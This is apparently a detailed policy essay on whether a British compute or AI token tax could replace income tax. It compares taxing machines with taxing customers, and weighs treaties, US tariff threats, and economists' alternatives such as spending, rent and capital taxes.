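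Nobody knows the right value of η for AI. It could be low for a company that has already replaced its accountants with AI and high for one that uses AI only for tasks it could easily do without. Sellers might also absorb some of the tax. IBC reports that the CMA found Microsoft and Amazon earning returns on cloud services well above their cost of capital, so they could afford to raise their prices by less than the full tax. That would protect sales but reduce their taxable profits.

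Companies could also reduce their tax bills by using more efficient chips. At a tax of £48 per kilowatt-hour, a chip that did the same work with half the electricity would save its owner £36 an hour, far more than the chip now rents for. Companies would quickly replace their old chips, and the tax would lose much of its base. Some would move their computing abroad.

A compute tax would reduce revenue from other taxes. A company that pays £100 in compute tax has £100 less profit, so it pays £25 less corporation tax, and the government gains only £75. If the company passes the tax on to business customers, their profits fall instead. To gain £464 billion after this loss, a 20 per cent tax would have to raise £618 billion, which would require a base of £3.1 trillion, equal to 81 per cent of GDP.

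The same adjustments reduce the revenue from the more modest tax. A 20 per cent tax on today's £77 billion of AI spending would raise £15 billion if nobody reacted. If η is 1, it would raise £12.8 billion. After losing some corporation tax, the government would keep £9.6 billion, a little more than inheritance tax raises.

### If AI took over the whole wage bill

Blomfield could fairly reply that today's spending says little about an economy run by AI. Britain first taxed petrol in 1909, when few people owned cars, and a calculation based on the petrol then on sale would have made the tax look trivial. Fuel duty now raises £24 billion a year. (That took more than a century, though, and it is still less than 2 per cent of government receipts.)

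If by 2031-32 employers spent on AI everything they would otherwise have spent on people, that spending would come to £2.1 trillion, assuming a labour share of 55 per cent of GDP. A 22 per cent tax on it would replace income tax, and a 35 per cent tax would replace National Insurance as well. The two existing taxes already take about a third of what people earn, so taxing the same money when it is spent on AI instead would require about the same rate.

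But employers switch to AI largely because it is cheaper, so most of the money they spend on staff would not move to AI companies. In the earlier example, software costing £8,250 replaced an accountant who cost the firm £68,250, including National Insurance. If AI replaced every job at the same relative cost, the tax base would be about an eighth as large, and the rate needed to replace income tax would rise from 22 to about 183 per cent.

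A tax rate of 183 per cent might not stop firms from using AI, because the software would cost about £23,400 after tax, still only a third of what the accountant cost. In principle, the state can tax AI at well over 100 per cent of its price, as long as the total stays below the cost of hiring a person. This is the best argument for Blomfield's arithmetic, and it makes such a high rate seem almost reasonable.

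The tax works only if firms can't get the same AI without paying it. In this example, a firm could save about £15,100 a year for each job by avoiding it. The tax would also have to cover AI that businesses buy. Its rate couldn't remain a fixed percentage if AI kept getting cheaper. If the software's price fell thirteenfold in a year, to about £635, a 183 per cent tax on it would raise less than £1,200.

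Otherwise, AI would have to stay expensive, and a tax on British data centres would depend on their earning far more per kilowatt-hour than they do now. If £2.1 trillion of work ran on the 20 billion kilowatt-hours that NESO forecasts for 2030, each kilowatt-hour would have to bring in about £105, compared with £1.33 at today's rent. A chip drawing 1.5 kilowatts would have to earn £157 an hour, roughly the cost of five professionals at £30 an hour each.

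A chip might do that much work, but its owner could charge the full price for the work only while chips were scarce. If other companies could buy more chips and offer the same work for £10 an hour, most of the benefit would go to customers. Hardware might become scarce, as Growiec and colleagues expect, but companies are building data centres as fast as they can, which makes computing less scarce.

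Very fast economic growth would lower the tax rate needed. If the economy in 2031-32 were twice as large as the OBR forecasts and half of its output went on AI, a 12 per cent tax on that spending would raise as much as the OBR expects from income tax that year, and a 19 per cent tax would cover National Insurance too. To reach that size, Britain's GDP would have to grow by about 19 per cent a year in cash terms, starting now, while the OBR expects 3.5 per cent next year.

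## What happens when the computers are in another country

Much of the AI that British firms use runs on computers abroad, and HMRC can't inspect a data centre in Virginia. Britain could tax the computers within its borders, whoever uses them, or the AI that British customers buy, wherever it runs. Blomfield's wording allows either tax, but the two would work very differently.

### A law firm under both taxes

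Suppose Britain charges a 20 per cent tax on machine time, and a London law firm pays an American AI company £1 million a year to draft contracts and review documents. The AI company spends £400,000 of that on machine time.

If the model runs in Britain, the data centre's operator owes HMRC £80,000 and probably passes the cost on. HMRC can visit the building, read the meter and seize equipment if the operator doesn't pay. But if the AI company sends the law firm's questions to Dublin, nobody owes Britain anything. Ireland could charge its own tax, and would keep the money. The switch requires only a change in software. The lawyers wouldn't notice the extra delay, because a signal's round trip from London takes about a hundredth of a second to Dublin and less than a tenth of a second to Virginia, while the model may need several seconds to write its answer.

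A 20 per cent tax on British customers would instead come to £200,000, because it applies to the whole price, and the location of the computers would make no difference. Each tax misses cases that the other covers:

| Case | Tax on machines in Britain | Tax on customers in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| London firm, model running in Britain | Yes | Yes |
| London firm, model running in Ireland or the US | No | Yes |
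| Paris firm, model running in Britain | Yes | No |
| London firm running an open model on its own British servers | Yes, unless small server rooms are exempt | No, because there is no sale |
| London firm buying finished legal work from a New York firm that used AI | No | No |

A tax on machines therefore makes British data centres more expensive than foreign ones for customers at home and abroad, whereas a tax on customers is the same whether they use British or foreign data centres.

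### How VAT handles foreign suppliers

Britain already taxes digital services from abroad through VAT. When the law firm buys AI from Ireland, the seller sends an invoice without British VAT. Under a rule called the reverse charge, the firm works out the 20 per cent itself and enters £200,000 on its VAT return as tax due. The firm normally reclaims the £200,000 on the same return because it charges its own clients VAT, so it pays no VAT on the purchase overall.

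A compute tax could copy the reverse charge without the right to reclaim. The law firm would then owe HMRC £200,000, and HMRC could collect it without the AI company's help. Banks are already close to this position because they charge no VAT on most of their services, so they can't reclaim most of the VAT on what they buy. A bank that spends £1 million on AI from Ireland may have to pay nearly all of the £200,000 in VAT.

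A foreign seller with private customers has to register with HMRC and charge VAT from its first British sale. It generally needs two matching pieces of evidence of where the customer is, such as a billing address and the location of the internet connection. Irwin and colleagues see collection in the customer's country as one of the token tax's main advantages, because countries with few chips and no AI companies would still get revenue. But under their exemption for businesses, the law firm would pay nothing.

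The law firm could try to avoid a customer tax by signing the contract through its New York office and letting the London lawyers log in. VAT depends on which office uses a service, so HMRC could still claim tax on London's share, but it would need the usage records. A safer way to avoid the tax is to import the finished work. If the firm sends its document review to lawyers in Dublin who use AI, it is buying legal services rather than AI, and HMRC could tax the AI only by finding out how the Dublin lawyers did the work. The European Union charges importers for the carbon emitted in making steel and cement, but emissions from a furnace are much easier to measure than the amount of AI used to write a legal opinion.

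A customer tax could also harm British law firms, because rivals in Dublin and New York could use untaxed AI and offer the same clients lower fees.

### A simulated economy that imports its AI

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, asked which taxes could still raise money if foreigners owned the AI. The simulation has 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world, and it records every payment as somebody else's receipt. Half of the workforce does routine work alongside robots, and half does mental work alongside AI. By the end of the simulation, machines do about 95 per cent of the routine tasks and 99 per cent of the mental ones.

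Wossnig treats Britain as the host country, where the robots are. A company in the United States or China owns the AI model and charges British businesses a licence fee on top of the cost of computing. The fee is a quarter of the value produced in the AI half of the economy, or about 13 per cent of national output. It is an economic rent, meaning profit beyond what the owner needs to justify the investment. In the main runs all the servers are in Britain, and in another run 80 per cent of them are abroad.

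Once the economy has largely automated, the taxes raise very different amounts. The last column divides the revenue by the rate to show roughly how much of the economy each tax falls on:

| Tax | Rate | Revenue, % of output | What it falls on, % of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporation tax alone | – | 0.0 | – |
| Tax on robots' income | 15% | 1.5 | 10 |
| Levy on AI revenue | 10% | 3.7 | 37 |
| Tax on licence fees leaving the country | 30% | 4.0 | 13 |

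Corporation tax raises nothing, because British businesses deduct the licence fee before calculating their profit, and competition among the owners of robots and servers drives the remaining profit down to zero. The robot tax is easy to collect, since a robot has to be where the work is, but it doesn't apply to the licence fee.

Wossnig marks the size of the licence fee and the three tax rates as illustrative. The rates have a large effect on the results. At 15 per cent, the tax on licence fees would raise about 2 per cent of output, not much more than the robot tax. If the taxes were all set at the same rate, whatever it was, the levy on AI revenue would raise the most because it falls on everything AI earns in the country as well as on the licence fee.

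The paper is weaker evidence on Blomfield's own proposal. Wossnig writes that compute and token taxes would leave most of the rent untaxed, but the simulation includes neither tax. That conclusion follows from the assumption that competition keeps the profit on machines low while the model's owner can charge a large markup. Growiec and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that machines become scarce and software cheap, and reach the opposite conclusion about what to tax.

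In the simulation, the levy still raised 3.7 per cent of output after most of the servers moved abroad. Wossnig acknowledges that this follows from defining the levy by where customers use the AI. A more serious threat is that the owner could record the licence fee in a low-tax country. As the simulated owner got better at shifting the fee, revenue from a combination of taxes fell from 7.6 to 5.3 per cent of output. A reverse charge would be harder to avoid this way, because the customer reports what it paid, wherever the seller records the income.

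Even the levy would not replace income tax, which now raises about 11.5 per cent of British GDP. The levy would need a rate of about 31 per cent to raise as much, and a higher one if AI companies responded by offering less in Britain. Wossnig's licence fee could also turn out far larger or smaller. In the most extreme run it approaches half of output, but AI companies have yet to make such profits. If free open models became good enough, competition would remove the rent and leave nothing to tax.

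### What tax treaties allow

International rules generally let a country tax a foreign company's profits only if they come from physical activity there. An AI company that serves British customers from Dublin may have some British staff and offices, but little of its profit will count as British.

Licence fees have even stronger protection. Britain's treaties with the United States and Ireland generally bar it from taxing royalties paid to companies there, so Wossnig's 30 per cent tax would breach both. Much of what customers pay for AI may not count as royalties, in which case the treaties normally treat it as ordinary business profit. A new American treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. Taxes on sales, such as VAT, generally fall outside these treaties, so a British tax on foreign AI would probably have to be a tax on sales.

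### The Digital Services Tax as a test

Britain's closest equivalent to a tax on foreign AI companies is the Digital Services Tax, a 2 per cent charge on large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. It applies only to groups whose revenue from these services exceeds £500 million worldwide and £25 million in Britain. The company providing the service owes the tax, so under a similar tax on AI the law firm would have nothing to report.

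As a piece of tax collection it has worked well. According to the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025), HMRC spent £6.3 million setting it up and has found no avoidance or fraud. Sales are harder to disguise than profits, because a company can't reduce them by inventing costs. Revenue has more than doubled in three years:

| Financial year | Revenue (£ million) |
|---|---|
| 2021-22 | 380 |
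| 2022-23 | 576 |
| 2023-24 | 678 |
| 2024-25 | 808 |

The first of these figures was almost 40 per cent above the government's original forecast. Some companies raised their prices to cover the tax, but British use of their services kept growing. The amounts are still tiny compared with income tax. In September, Tax Justice UK published a letter from campaign groups asking ministers to extend the tax to AI companies (*Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax*, 2026). Taxing all of the estimated £34 billion that Britain spends on AI outside infrastructure would raise about £700 million at the present rate.

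### American retaliation

The tax has caused far more trouble with the US government than with the companies that pay it. Between 2019 and 2021 the United States investigated digital taxes in Britain and several other countries, decided on 25 per cent tariffs, then suspended them. In November 2025 the then Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, kept the tax in her Budget. Within weeks the United States paused a technology agreement with Britain, as City AM's *Autumn Budget 2025* (2025) reported.

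In April 2026, President Trump threatened Britain with a "big tariff" over its digital services tax (Lacey, 2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*). In June he threatened every country that has such a tax with a 100 per cent tariff, and the European Union refused to give way (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). By August the British government had signalled that it might reconsider its tax, after American officials said the threat was "not a bluff" (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Canada and India have dropped their taxes, but Britain still has its own, and the OBR's October forecast includes £1.1 billion from it this year.

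The government has good reason to hesitate over a tax as small as the Digital Services Tax. Britain sells the United States about £60 billion of goods a year. If the state collects about 40p in tax from each pound of output, a 5 per cent fall in those sales could cost it as much as the tax raises, assuming the exporters found no other buyers. A 100 per cent tariff would probably reduce sales by much more. Koopman (2026), in *UK firms ‘bracing for change’ as Trump revives tariff threat*, reported warnings from business groups that a dispute could cost manufacturers billions.

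The same threat would be much weaker against a tax that raised £365 billion. Even if Britain lost all of its goods exports to the United States, it would directly lose only about £24 billion in tax. Wossnig similarly argues that giving in becomes more expensive as AI takes a larger share of the economy. But the United States could use other threats by then. It already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and if British offices ran on American AI, Britain could hardly risk losing access to it. A government that feared this could support open models instead, which would reduce the foreign companies' profits but raise no money.

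### Tax breaks for data centres

A tax on machines would provoke the US government less, because British owners of data centres would pay it too. But it would work against governments' current efforts to attract data centres. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of them, exempts their equipment from sales tax. The exemption cost $928 million in the 2023 financial year.

Britain gives many commercial data centres a 92 per cent discount on the Climate Change Levy if they meet energy-efficiency targets, so they pay a levy of less than a tenth of a penny per kilowatt-hour. A compute tax of 27p per kilowatt-hour would be several hundred times as much. Companies can also usually deduct the full cost of servers, like that of most other machinery, from their taxable profits in the first year. A profitable company that buys £100 million of new servers therefore cuts its corporation tax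 by £25 million that year.

The latest British proposal would change who receives the tax rather than how much operators pay. Councils in England's AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres, are to keep all the growth in their business rates for 25 years. In October an industry taskforce that includes Nvidia, Microsoft and Cisco asked ministers to let councils that host data centres keep more of this money, which it hopes will reduce local opposition, according to EconoTimes' *UK AI Taskforce Seeks Business-Rate Incentives for Data Center Hosts* (2026). Donald Campbell of the campaign group Foxglove objected that companies "would not pay a penny more" while national services such as the NHS could lose out.

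If a new data centre pays £10 million a year in rates, its bill is the same whether the council or the Treasury gets the money. But a government that expected taxes on data centres to replace income tax would be unlikely to make local councils a promise of that revenue lasting until the 2050s.

### Whether data centres can leave

Supporters of a tax on machines can reply that data centres are hard to move, because a company can fly its chips to another country but not its building or grid connection. Other countries may also lack room for more data centres. Data centres already use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and for several years the grid operator there accepted almost no new ones around Dublin. In Britain, the queue for grid connections adds up to about 30 times the capacity of today's data centres.

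A scarce site can bear some tax without closing. If a chip in Britain rents for £2 an hour and the owner needs £1.60 to cover all costs and a normal return, the other 40p is economic rent from having a connected site when others don't. The owner would still be better off staying with a tax of 30p an hour, but a tax of 50p would make the site a bad investment. Even then, the owner might keep running the existing chips because it has already paid for them.

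Chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. Wossnig assumes that AI computing equipment loses 18 per cent of its value each year, so if an owner stopped replacing it, only 37 per cent of the value would be left after five years. The owner could shift its computing abroad by installing new chips there, without moving the old ones. A sudden tax could therefore raise a lot of money for a year or two and then lose most of its base before April 2032.

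Some computing would stay because the customer insisted on it, as defence agencies and parts of the NHS might. Training is much easier to move, since no customer is waiting for an answer. The shortage of connections therefore supports a moderate tax on British data centres while it lasts. It gives much less support to the rate needed to replace income tax, which would be £48 per kilowatt-hour at today's electricity use.

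### The prospects for an agreement

If every country taxed machines at the same rate, companies would save no tax by moving them. But a country that didn't adopt the tax could attract the data centres, so each government would have a reason to wait for the others to act first. A customer tax avoids this problem because Britain can tax its own customers whatever Ireland does. Britain needs other countries mainly for protection against American retaliation and for access to AI companies' records. The National reported that the Institute for Public Policy Research, a London think tank, expects its proposed token tax to need international co-operation, partly because the AI companies would have to accept continuous audits.

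Countries have tried to agree on something similar for the profits of large multinationals. The plan, Pillar One, would let governments tax part of those profits where the customers are, even if the company has no office there. In return, governments would give up taxes like the Digital Services Tax. It would apply to companies with sales of more than €20 billion, and to a quarter of their profit above 10 per cent of sales.

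Suppose an AI company has worldwide sales of £20 billion, a profit of £5 billion and 4 per cent of its customers in Britain. Its profit above 10 per cent of sales is £3 billion, and a quarter of that is £750 million. Britain's share would be £30 million, on which it would collect £7.5 million in corporation tax. A 2 per cent tax on the company's British sales would raise about £16 million. If the company made a loss, as several AI companies do, Pillar One would give Britain nothing.

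The United States is home to most of the large AI companies, so it gains if countries tax profits where the owner is. Britain and most of Europe buy their AI from abroad, so they gain if countries tax those profits where the customer is. A companion agreement, Pillar Two, set a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large companies' profits. Britain and the EU have adopted it, but in January 2026 the countries involved agreed to exempt American groups from its main rules.

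Work on these reforms began in 2013, but governments did not agree on the outline of Pillar One until 2021, and in November 2025 they still had no final agreement. If talks on a compute tax began now and went at the same speed, they would still be unfinished in 2038.

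## What economists would tax instead, and the case for taxing compute

Britain could replace lost income tax without taxing compute. If AI takes over paid work, the money that used to be paid as wages will go to someone else, and the government can tax it when people spend it, when companies report a profit or when investors sell their shares. Many public-finance economists prefer these taxes to a tax on compute.

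### Why economists avoid taxing what firms use

In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that a government with a full set of other taxes should not tax the things firms use to produce. Suppose a paralegal can check a lease for £100 and AI can do it for £80. The government could tax the AI, or it could tax the finished work however the law firm does it:

| | 50% tax on compute | 25% tax on the finished work |
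|---|---|---|
| Price if AI does the work | £120 | £100 |
| Price if the paralegal does it | £100 | £125 |
| What the firm chooses | The paralegal | AI |
| What the client pays | £100 | £100 |
| What the government gets | £0 | £20 |

The client pays £100 in both cases. Under the compute tax, the firm spends £100 on a job that AI could have done for £80, and the £20 difference is wasted. Under the tax on finished work, the firm uses the cheaper method, the government gets the £20, and the paralegal is free to do something else. Economists call this production efficiency. VAT follows the same principle, which is why most firms can reclaim it.

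Diamond and Mirrlees's proof assumes that the government can set a separate tax on every product and every kind of work, and can tax away pure profit. No real government can do all of this. A government with these powers could help paralegals by cutting the tax on their pay, so it would not need to protect their jobs. The example also assumes that the paralegal can find other work worth about £100.

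### Taxing spending first and AI capital later

Korinek and Lockwood apply this reasoning to an economy in which machines can do nearly all valuable work. They divide the change into two stages. In the first, people earn little from work but still buy most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems use up most of the output themselves, for example by building more data centres. A different tax does most of the work in each:

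| | Taxes on wages | Taxes on spending | Taxes on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Main role | Supporting | Supporting |
| Stage 1 | Irrelevant | Main role | Supporting |
| Stage 2 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Main role |

A tax on spending works in the first stage because it reaches people who live off wealth as well as people who live off wages. For a worker, a 25 per cent tax on spending is the same as a 20 per cent tax on pay. Someone who earns £100 either pays £20 and spends £80, or keeps the £100 and pays £20 of tax on £80 of goods. In general, a spending tax at rate t equals an income tax at rate t / (1 + t). Unlike a tax on pay, a spending tax also applies to whatever the owner of £10 million of AI shares buys with that wealth.

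A tax on the normal return to capital reaches the same owner but discourages saving. Someone who saves £100 at 5 per cent interest has £432 after 30 years. If the government takes 40 per cent of the interest every year, that person has £243, or 44 per cent less. A spending tax with a constant rate takes the same share whether people spend now or in 30 years, so it gives them no reason to spend early.

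Korinek and Lockwood therefore place compute taxes mainly in the second stage. Chips and data centres are capital that companies can keep building, and taxing them leads companies to build fewer. In the first stage, a compute tax is only a fallback for a government that can't raise enough by taxing spending. A tax on the AI tokens people use at home belongs in the first stage because it is a tax on spending.

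Blomfield describes the first stage, when people have lost their jobs and still need public services, but proposes the tax that suits the second. The second stage is a long way off. Gartner forecasts that spending on AI infrastructure will reach $1.43 trillion this year, a little over 1 per cent of the world's output.

### The best tax rate on AI capital

In the second stage, a spending tax fails because no person is spending. An AI company could sell £100 billion of services to other AI companies and invest all the revenue in new chips, and the government would collect no VAT. Korinek and Lockwood compare the AI's capital to a growing tree. If the government harvests more of the tree this year, people have more to live on now, but the tree is smaller next year.

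In their model, the AI owns capital K and turns it into AK over a year, counting both new output and what is left of the old capital. It uses some of this for its own purposes and keeps the share γ. The government takes a fraction τ of what remains and gives it to people, and the rest becomes next year's capital:

People receive: τ × γAK

Next year's capital: (1 − τ) × γAK

After t years the capital has shrunk by a factor of (1 − τ)^t compared with a world without the tax, so what people receive in year t is proportional to τ(1 − τ)^t. The model assumes that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, so wellbeing depends on the logarithm of consumption. It also assumes that people value each year's wellbeing at β times the previous year's, where β is a little below 1. Adding up all future years gives:

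ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)² + terms that don't depend on τ

The first term rises with the tax rate and the second falls. The total is highest where a slightly higher rate adds as much to the first as it takes from the second:

1 / [τ(1 − β)] = β / [(1 − τ)(1 − β)²]

This simplifies to τ = 1 − β. If people value next year's wellbeing at 96 per cent of this year's, the best rate is 4 per cent a year. The formula no longer contains A or γ, so the rate does not depend on how productive the AI is or what goals it has.

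The 4 per cent rate applies to the whole stock of capital as well as the year's income from it, so the tax takes a much larger share of the year's gain. Suppose £1,000 billion of AI capital becomes £1,200 billion in a year, after the AI's own spending. The tax takes £48 billion, which is 24 per cent of the £200 billion gain. The rate also depends on the assumption about wellbeing. If extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, they have less reason to wait for growth, and Korinek and Lockwood's alternative example gives a rate of about 11 per cent. That would take roughly £127 billion, or nearly two-thirds of the gain.

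A 4 per cent tax would need a base of £9.1 trillion, almost three times Britain's GDP, to raise the £365 billion that income tax brings in this year. Even at the higher rate, the base would have to be about £3.5 trillion.

### Whether people without pay could support a spending tax

VAT would have to roughly triple to replace income tax at today's level of spending. If it kept its present exemptions and reduced rates, the standard rate would rise from 20 to nearly 60 per cent. If it covered everything households buy, including food and housing, a rate of about 32 per cent would be enough. (This assumes household spending of about 60 per cent of GDP.)

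People who lose their wages buy less, which is the obvious objection to taxing consumption instead. Irwin and colleagues warn that high unemployment would therefore erode both main sources of public money, taxes on pay and taxes on consumption. If £100 billion of take-home pay went to shareholders who spent half of it, instead of workers who would have spent 95 per cent, spending would fall by £45 billion. VAT makes up a sixth of a fully taxed price, so the government would lose up to £7.5 billion in VAT.

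Korinek and Lockwood would answer that the government taxes the £45 billion later, when shareholders spend it. They also assume the government pays everyone an equal sum, which the poorest would mostly spend. But a shareholder may wait decades to spend the money, or spend it in Monaco. Foreign owners of AI companies will spend most of their share outside Britain. A spending tax therefore works better for the United States, where many of the owners live, than for Britain.

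Spending taxes also take a larger share of income from the poor, who save little. Growiec and colleagues find that a consumption tax reduces inequality if the government hands out the proceeds equally, but by less than a tax aimed at capital. Very high rates would also change how people use their free time, and people without jobs would have plenty of it. Korinek and Lockwood point out that a tax on goods makes washing dishes by hand more attractive than buying a dishwasher, because free time isn't taxed.

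### Taxing economic rent

Economic rent is the return beyond what investors need to make an investment worthwhile, so the government can in theory tax nearly all of it without discouraging investment. Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on rent to matter more as labour's share of income falls. They mention land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits, unique datasets and the profits of AI monopolies as possible targets.

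A cash-flow tax can tax rent without taxing the normal return. The company deducts the full cost of an investment at once, the government refunds part of any loss, and the company can't deduct interest. At a rate of 25 per cent, a company that spends £100 on servers gets £25 back and has £75 of its own money at stake. If the normal return is 10 per cent and the servers bring in £110, the government takes £27.50. That is its £25 plus a normal return, so it has gained nothing overall. If the servers bring in £150, the government takes £37.50, which is £10 more. The company still makes 50 per cent on its £75, the same rate it would have made on £100 without the tax.

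Such a tax is difficult to run. The government would have to pay AI companies large sums while they made losses. It could also mistake a lucky return for rent. If ten companies each invest £10 billion, nine fail and one brings in £110 billion, the winner seems to have made an enormous excess profit. But the ten companies together made a return of only 10 per cent, and a government that took the winner's profit without sharing the losses would discourage future investment.

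Land is easier to tax because it can't leave the country. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources, including land, earn less than 5 per cent of all income. If that is true of Britain, a tax that took all of that income would raise under £160 billion, less than half of what income tax raises.

### Higher taxes on profits and capital gains

OpenAI published its own proposals on 6 April 2026. Angelo (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* that they include higher taxes on company profits and on the capital gains of the richest, and possibly "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns". The company also suggested exploring "taxes related to automated labor", which could include a token tax. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls these ideas a starting point for discussion.

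Profit taxes suit OpenAI better than a compute tax would. The company is losing money, so a higher tax on profits would cost it nothing for now, while a compute tax would immediately raise one of its largest costs. OpenAI's interest in the outcome doesn't make the proposal wrong, and people with no stake in the company have made similar proposals.

*How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) recommends that Congress, at minimum, strengthen the income taxes it already has. The paper was written for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), an American research group that favours more progressive taxes. Under current law, an investor whose AI shares rise from $1 million to $11 million owes no tax on the gain until selling them. If the investor dies first, the heirs never pay income tax on that gain. One bill the paper describes would tax gains on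 traded shares every year, and others would tax the gains of the rich at the same rates as wages.

They also object to how American tax law treats machines. A company that borrows $500,000 to buy a machine can deduct the whole cost in the first year, even if it repays the loan over ten. A company that pays a worker $50,000 a year for ten years deducts the wages as it pays them. At a tax rate of 21 per cent and an interest rate of 5 per cent, the earlier deduction is worth about $24,000 to the first company. Wamhoff and colleagues want companies to deduct the cost gradually, as the machine wears out.

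Korinek and Lockwood would disagree with that remedy, because immediate deduction keeps a profit tax from falling on the normal return. Both groups see a problem in combining immediate deduction with interest deductions, because together they can subsidize borrowing to buy machines. A government could end that subsidy by restricting the interest deduction alone. The two groups would still disagree about whether to tax the normal return at all, which depends on how much investment the country would lose by taxing it.

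*Britain needs a new tax settlement for the age of AI*, published by the centre-left group Progress, recommends raising VAT, corporation tax and capital gains tax instead of taxing AI directly. It compares the 20 per cent VAT on an AI agent with income tax and National Insurance, which took 31.4 per cent of the average cost of employing someone in 2025. The comparison understates AI's tax advantage, since most businesses can reclaim the VAT. Progress would spend some of the new revenue on a tax credit for people in work that gives the most to low earners.

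At today's profits, corporation tax would need an impossible rate of about 110 per cent to replace income tax. But if half of all wages and salaries became profits and GDP stayed the same, taxable profits would rise from about £430 billion to £1,060 billion, and a rate of 44 per cent would be enough. Britain's main rate was higher than that, at 52 per cent, for a decade from 1973. The calculation assumes that the profits stay in Britain, but in Wossnig's simulation they left the country as licence fees.

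### Public shareholdings

A government could also own part of AI companies. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes a national investment fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. AI companies would put in some of the initial money, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports that Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, has suggested ending federal income tax for Americans who earn less than $100,000, which is closer to Blomfield's idea.

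Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a more drastic bill in July. According to Wamhoff and colleagues, it would make the largest American AI companies pay a one-time tax of half their stock to a public fund with an independent board. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion at first and pay out 5 per cent a year, or around $1,000 for each American. The annual payout would total $350 billion, roughly an eighth of what federal income tax raises, and would go to citizens instead of paying for public services.

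In theory, a one-time tax on existing wealth does no economic damage, because companies have already made the investments. Korinek and Lockwood doubt that it could work in practice, because investors who had lost half of their shares once would expect it to happen again. Korinek and Lockwood prefer that the government gradually buy shares with tax revenue and hold them in a fund. The fund would act as insurance against AI taking people's jobs, because it would grow as revenue from taxes on wages fell. If AI disappoints, the fund would earn little, but people would keep their wages.

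Britain has little time to build such a fund by 2032. If it put £10 billion a year into AI shares and earned annual returns of 8 per cent, it would own about £59 billion after five years. Paying out 5 per cent of that would give it about £3 billion a year. To match income tax revenue at the same payout rate, the fund would need £7.3 trillion, nearly five times what Norway's oil fund, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, was worth at the end of 2025.

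Parliament also can't order an American company to hand half of its stock to the Treasury. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal that might avoid this problem, in which companies contribute to a fund according to their sales in each country. Citizens would hold equal shares that they couldn't sell, because otherwise many would soon sell them to the rich. This policy is known as universal basic capital. Growiec and colleagues find that it is the only one in their survey that changes who owns the machines as well as who gets the income.

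### The IPPR's plan for Britain

In August 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) published a plan by Ben Ansell, a professor at Oxford, that combines several of these taxes. Most of his proposals, summarised in IPPR's *Taxing times*, have nothing to do with AI. Ansell would tax capital gains at income tax rates, with an allowance to protect normal returns, as IPPR's *Nearly four-fifths of Britain’s rising fiscal costs will come from ageing* explains. He would replace council tax and stamp duty with an annual tax of about 0.65 per cent on the value of property.

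For an economy transformed by AI, he suggests three further taxes:

1. A progressive tax on consumption, with a tax-free allowance or a basic income to protect the poor.
2. The international token tax mentioned earlier.
3. A tax on unearned returns from AI, in case the wealth becomes so concentrated that most people could no longer afford to buy much.

The order is close to Korinek and Lockwood's, with taxes on spending first and taxes on capital only in the extreme case. Under a progressive consumption tax, people would report their income, subtract what they saved, and pay tax on the difference at rising rates, without having to keep receipts. Someone with an income of £200,000 who saved £120,000 would pay tax on £80,000. This would need much the same annual return as income tax does now, so abolishing income tax could leave its paperwork in place.

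Ansell treats AI as a smaller problem than ageing. The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026) reports his estimate that ageing could add pressure worth almost 10 per cent of GDP to the public finances by 2075. The OBR's scenario in which AI halves the share of wages costs less than 4 per cent. Britain may therefore need most of these taxes whatever happens to AI, and a government that had already introduced them would need a compute tax less. The National also describes the IPPR as close to the leadership team of the new prime minister, Andy Burnham.

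### The case for taxing compute

The best practical argument for a compute tax is that chips and electricity are easy to measure, whereas calculating economic rent requires an estimate. A company can use accounting to erase its reported profit, but it still needs the machines. If chips are scarce, part of what their owners earn is rent, so a compute tax is a crude way to tax that rent.

A compute tax might also slow the replacement of workers. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, argue that a government can improve people's lives by encouraging inventions that raise the value of labour and discouraging those that replace it. A company that develops a robot that pushes down wages across an industry ignores the harm to workers elsewhere. A tax on robots makes the company take some of that harm into account. Such a tax matters most where unemployment benefits are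 poor, because the government can't easily compensate workers who lose out.

Other models support a tax of this kind for a limited time. *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) found that a government should tax robots while some routine workers are still in the workforce but too late in their careers to change occupation. Once those workers retire, the best tax on robots is zero. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) found that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile when people in mental work start to consider switching to manual jobs, as would happen if AI lowered accountants' pay until some of them thought about becoming roofers.

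A compute tax is a blunt tool for this purpose because it raises the price of AI that helps a nurse as much as AI that replaces an accountant. In April IPPR recommended changing taxes and subsidies to reward firms that make workers more productive instead of automating their jobs. But someone would then have to decide which firms are doing which. Wamhoff and colleagues give the example of a law firm that buys AI and hires fewer young lawyers without dismissing anyone. A new firm that never employed young lawyers would be even harder to judge. A compute tax at least avoids these disputes, because it doesn't depend on proving that a job was lost.

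The tax would also have to be very high to save many jobs. In the earlier example, the firm would keep its accountant only if the tax on the software exceeded 727 per cent. A moderate tax would change a firm's choice only where AI and people cost about the same, and falling AI prices would soon cancel that effect.

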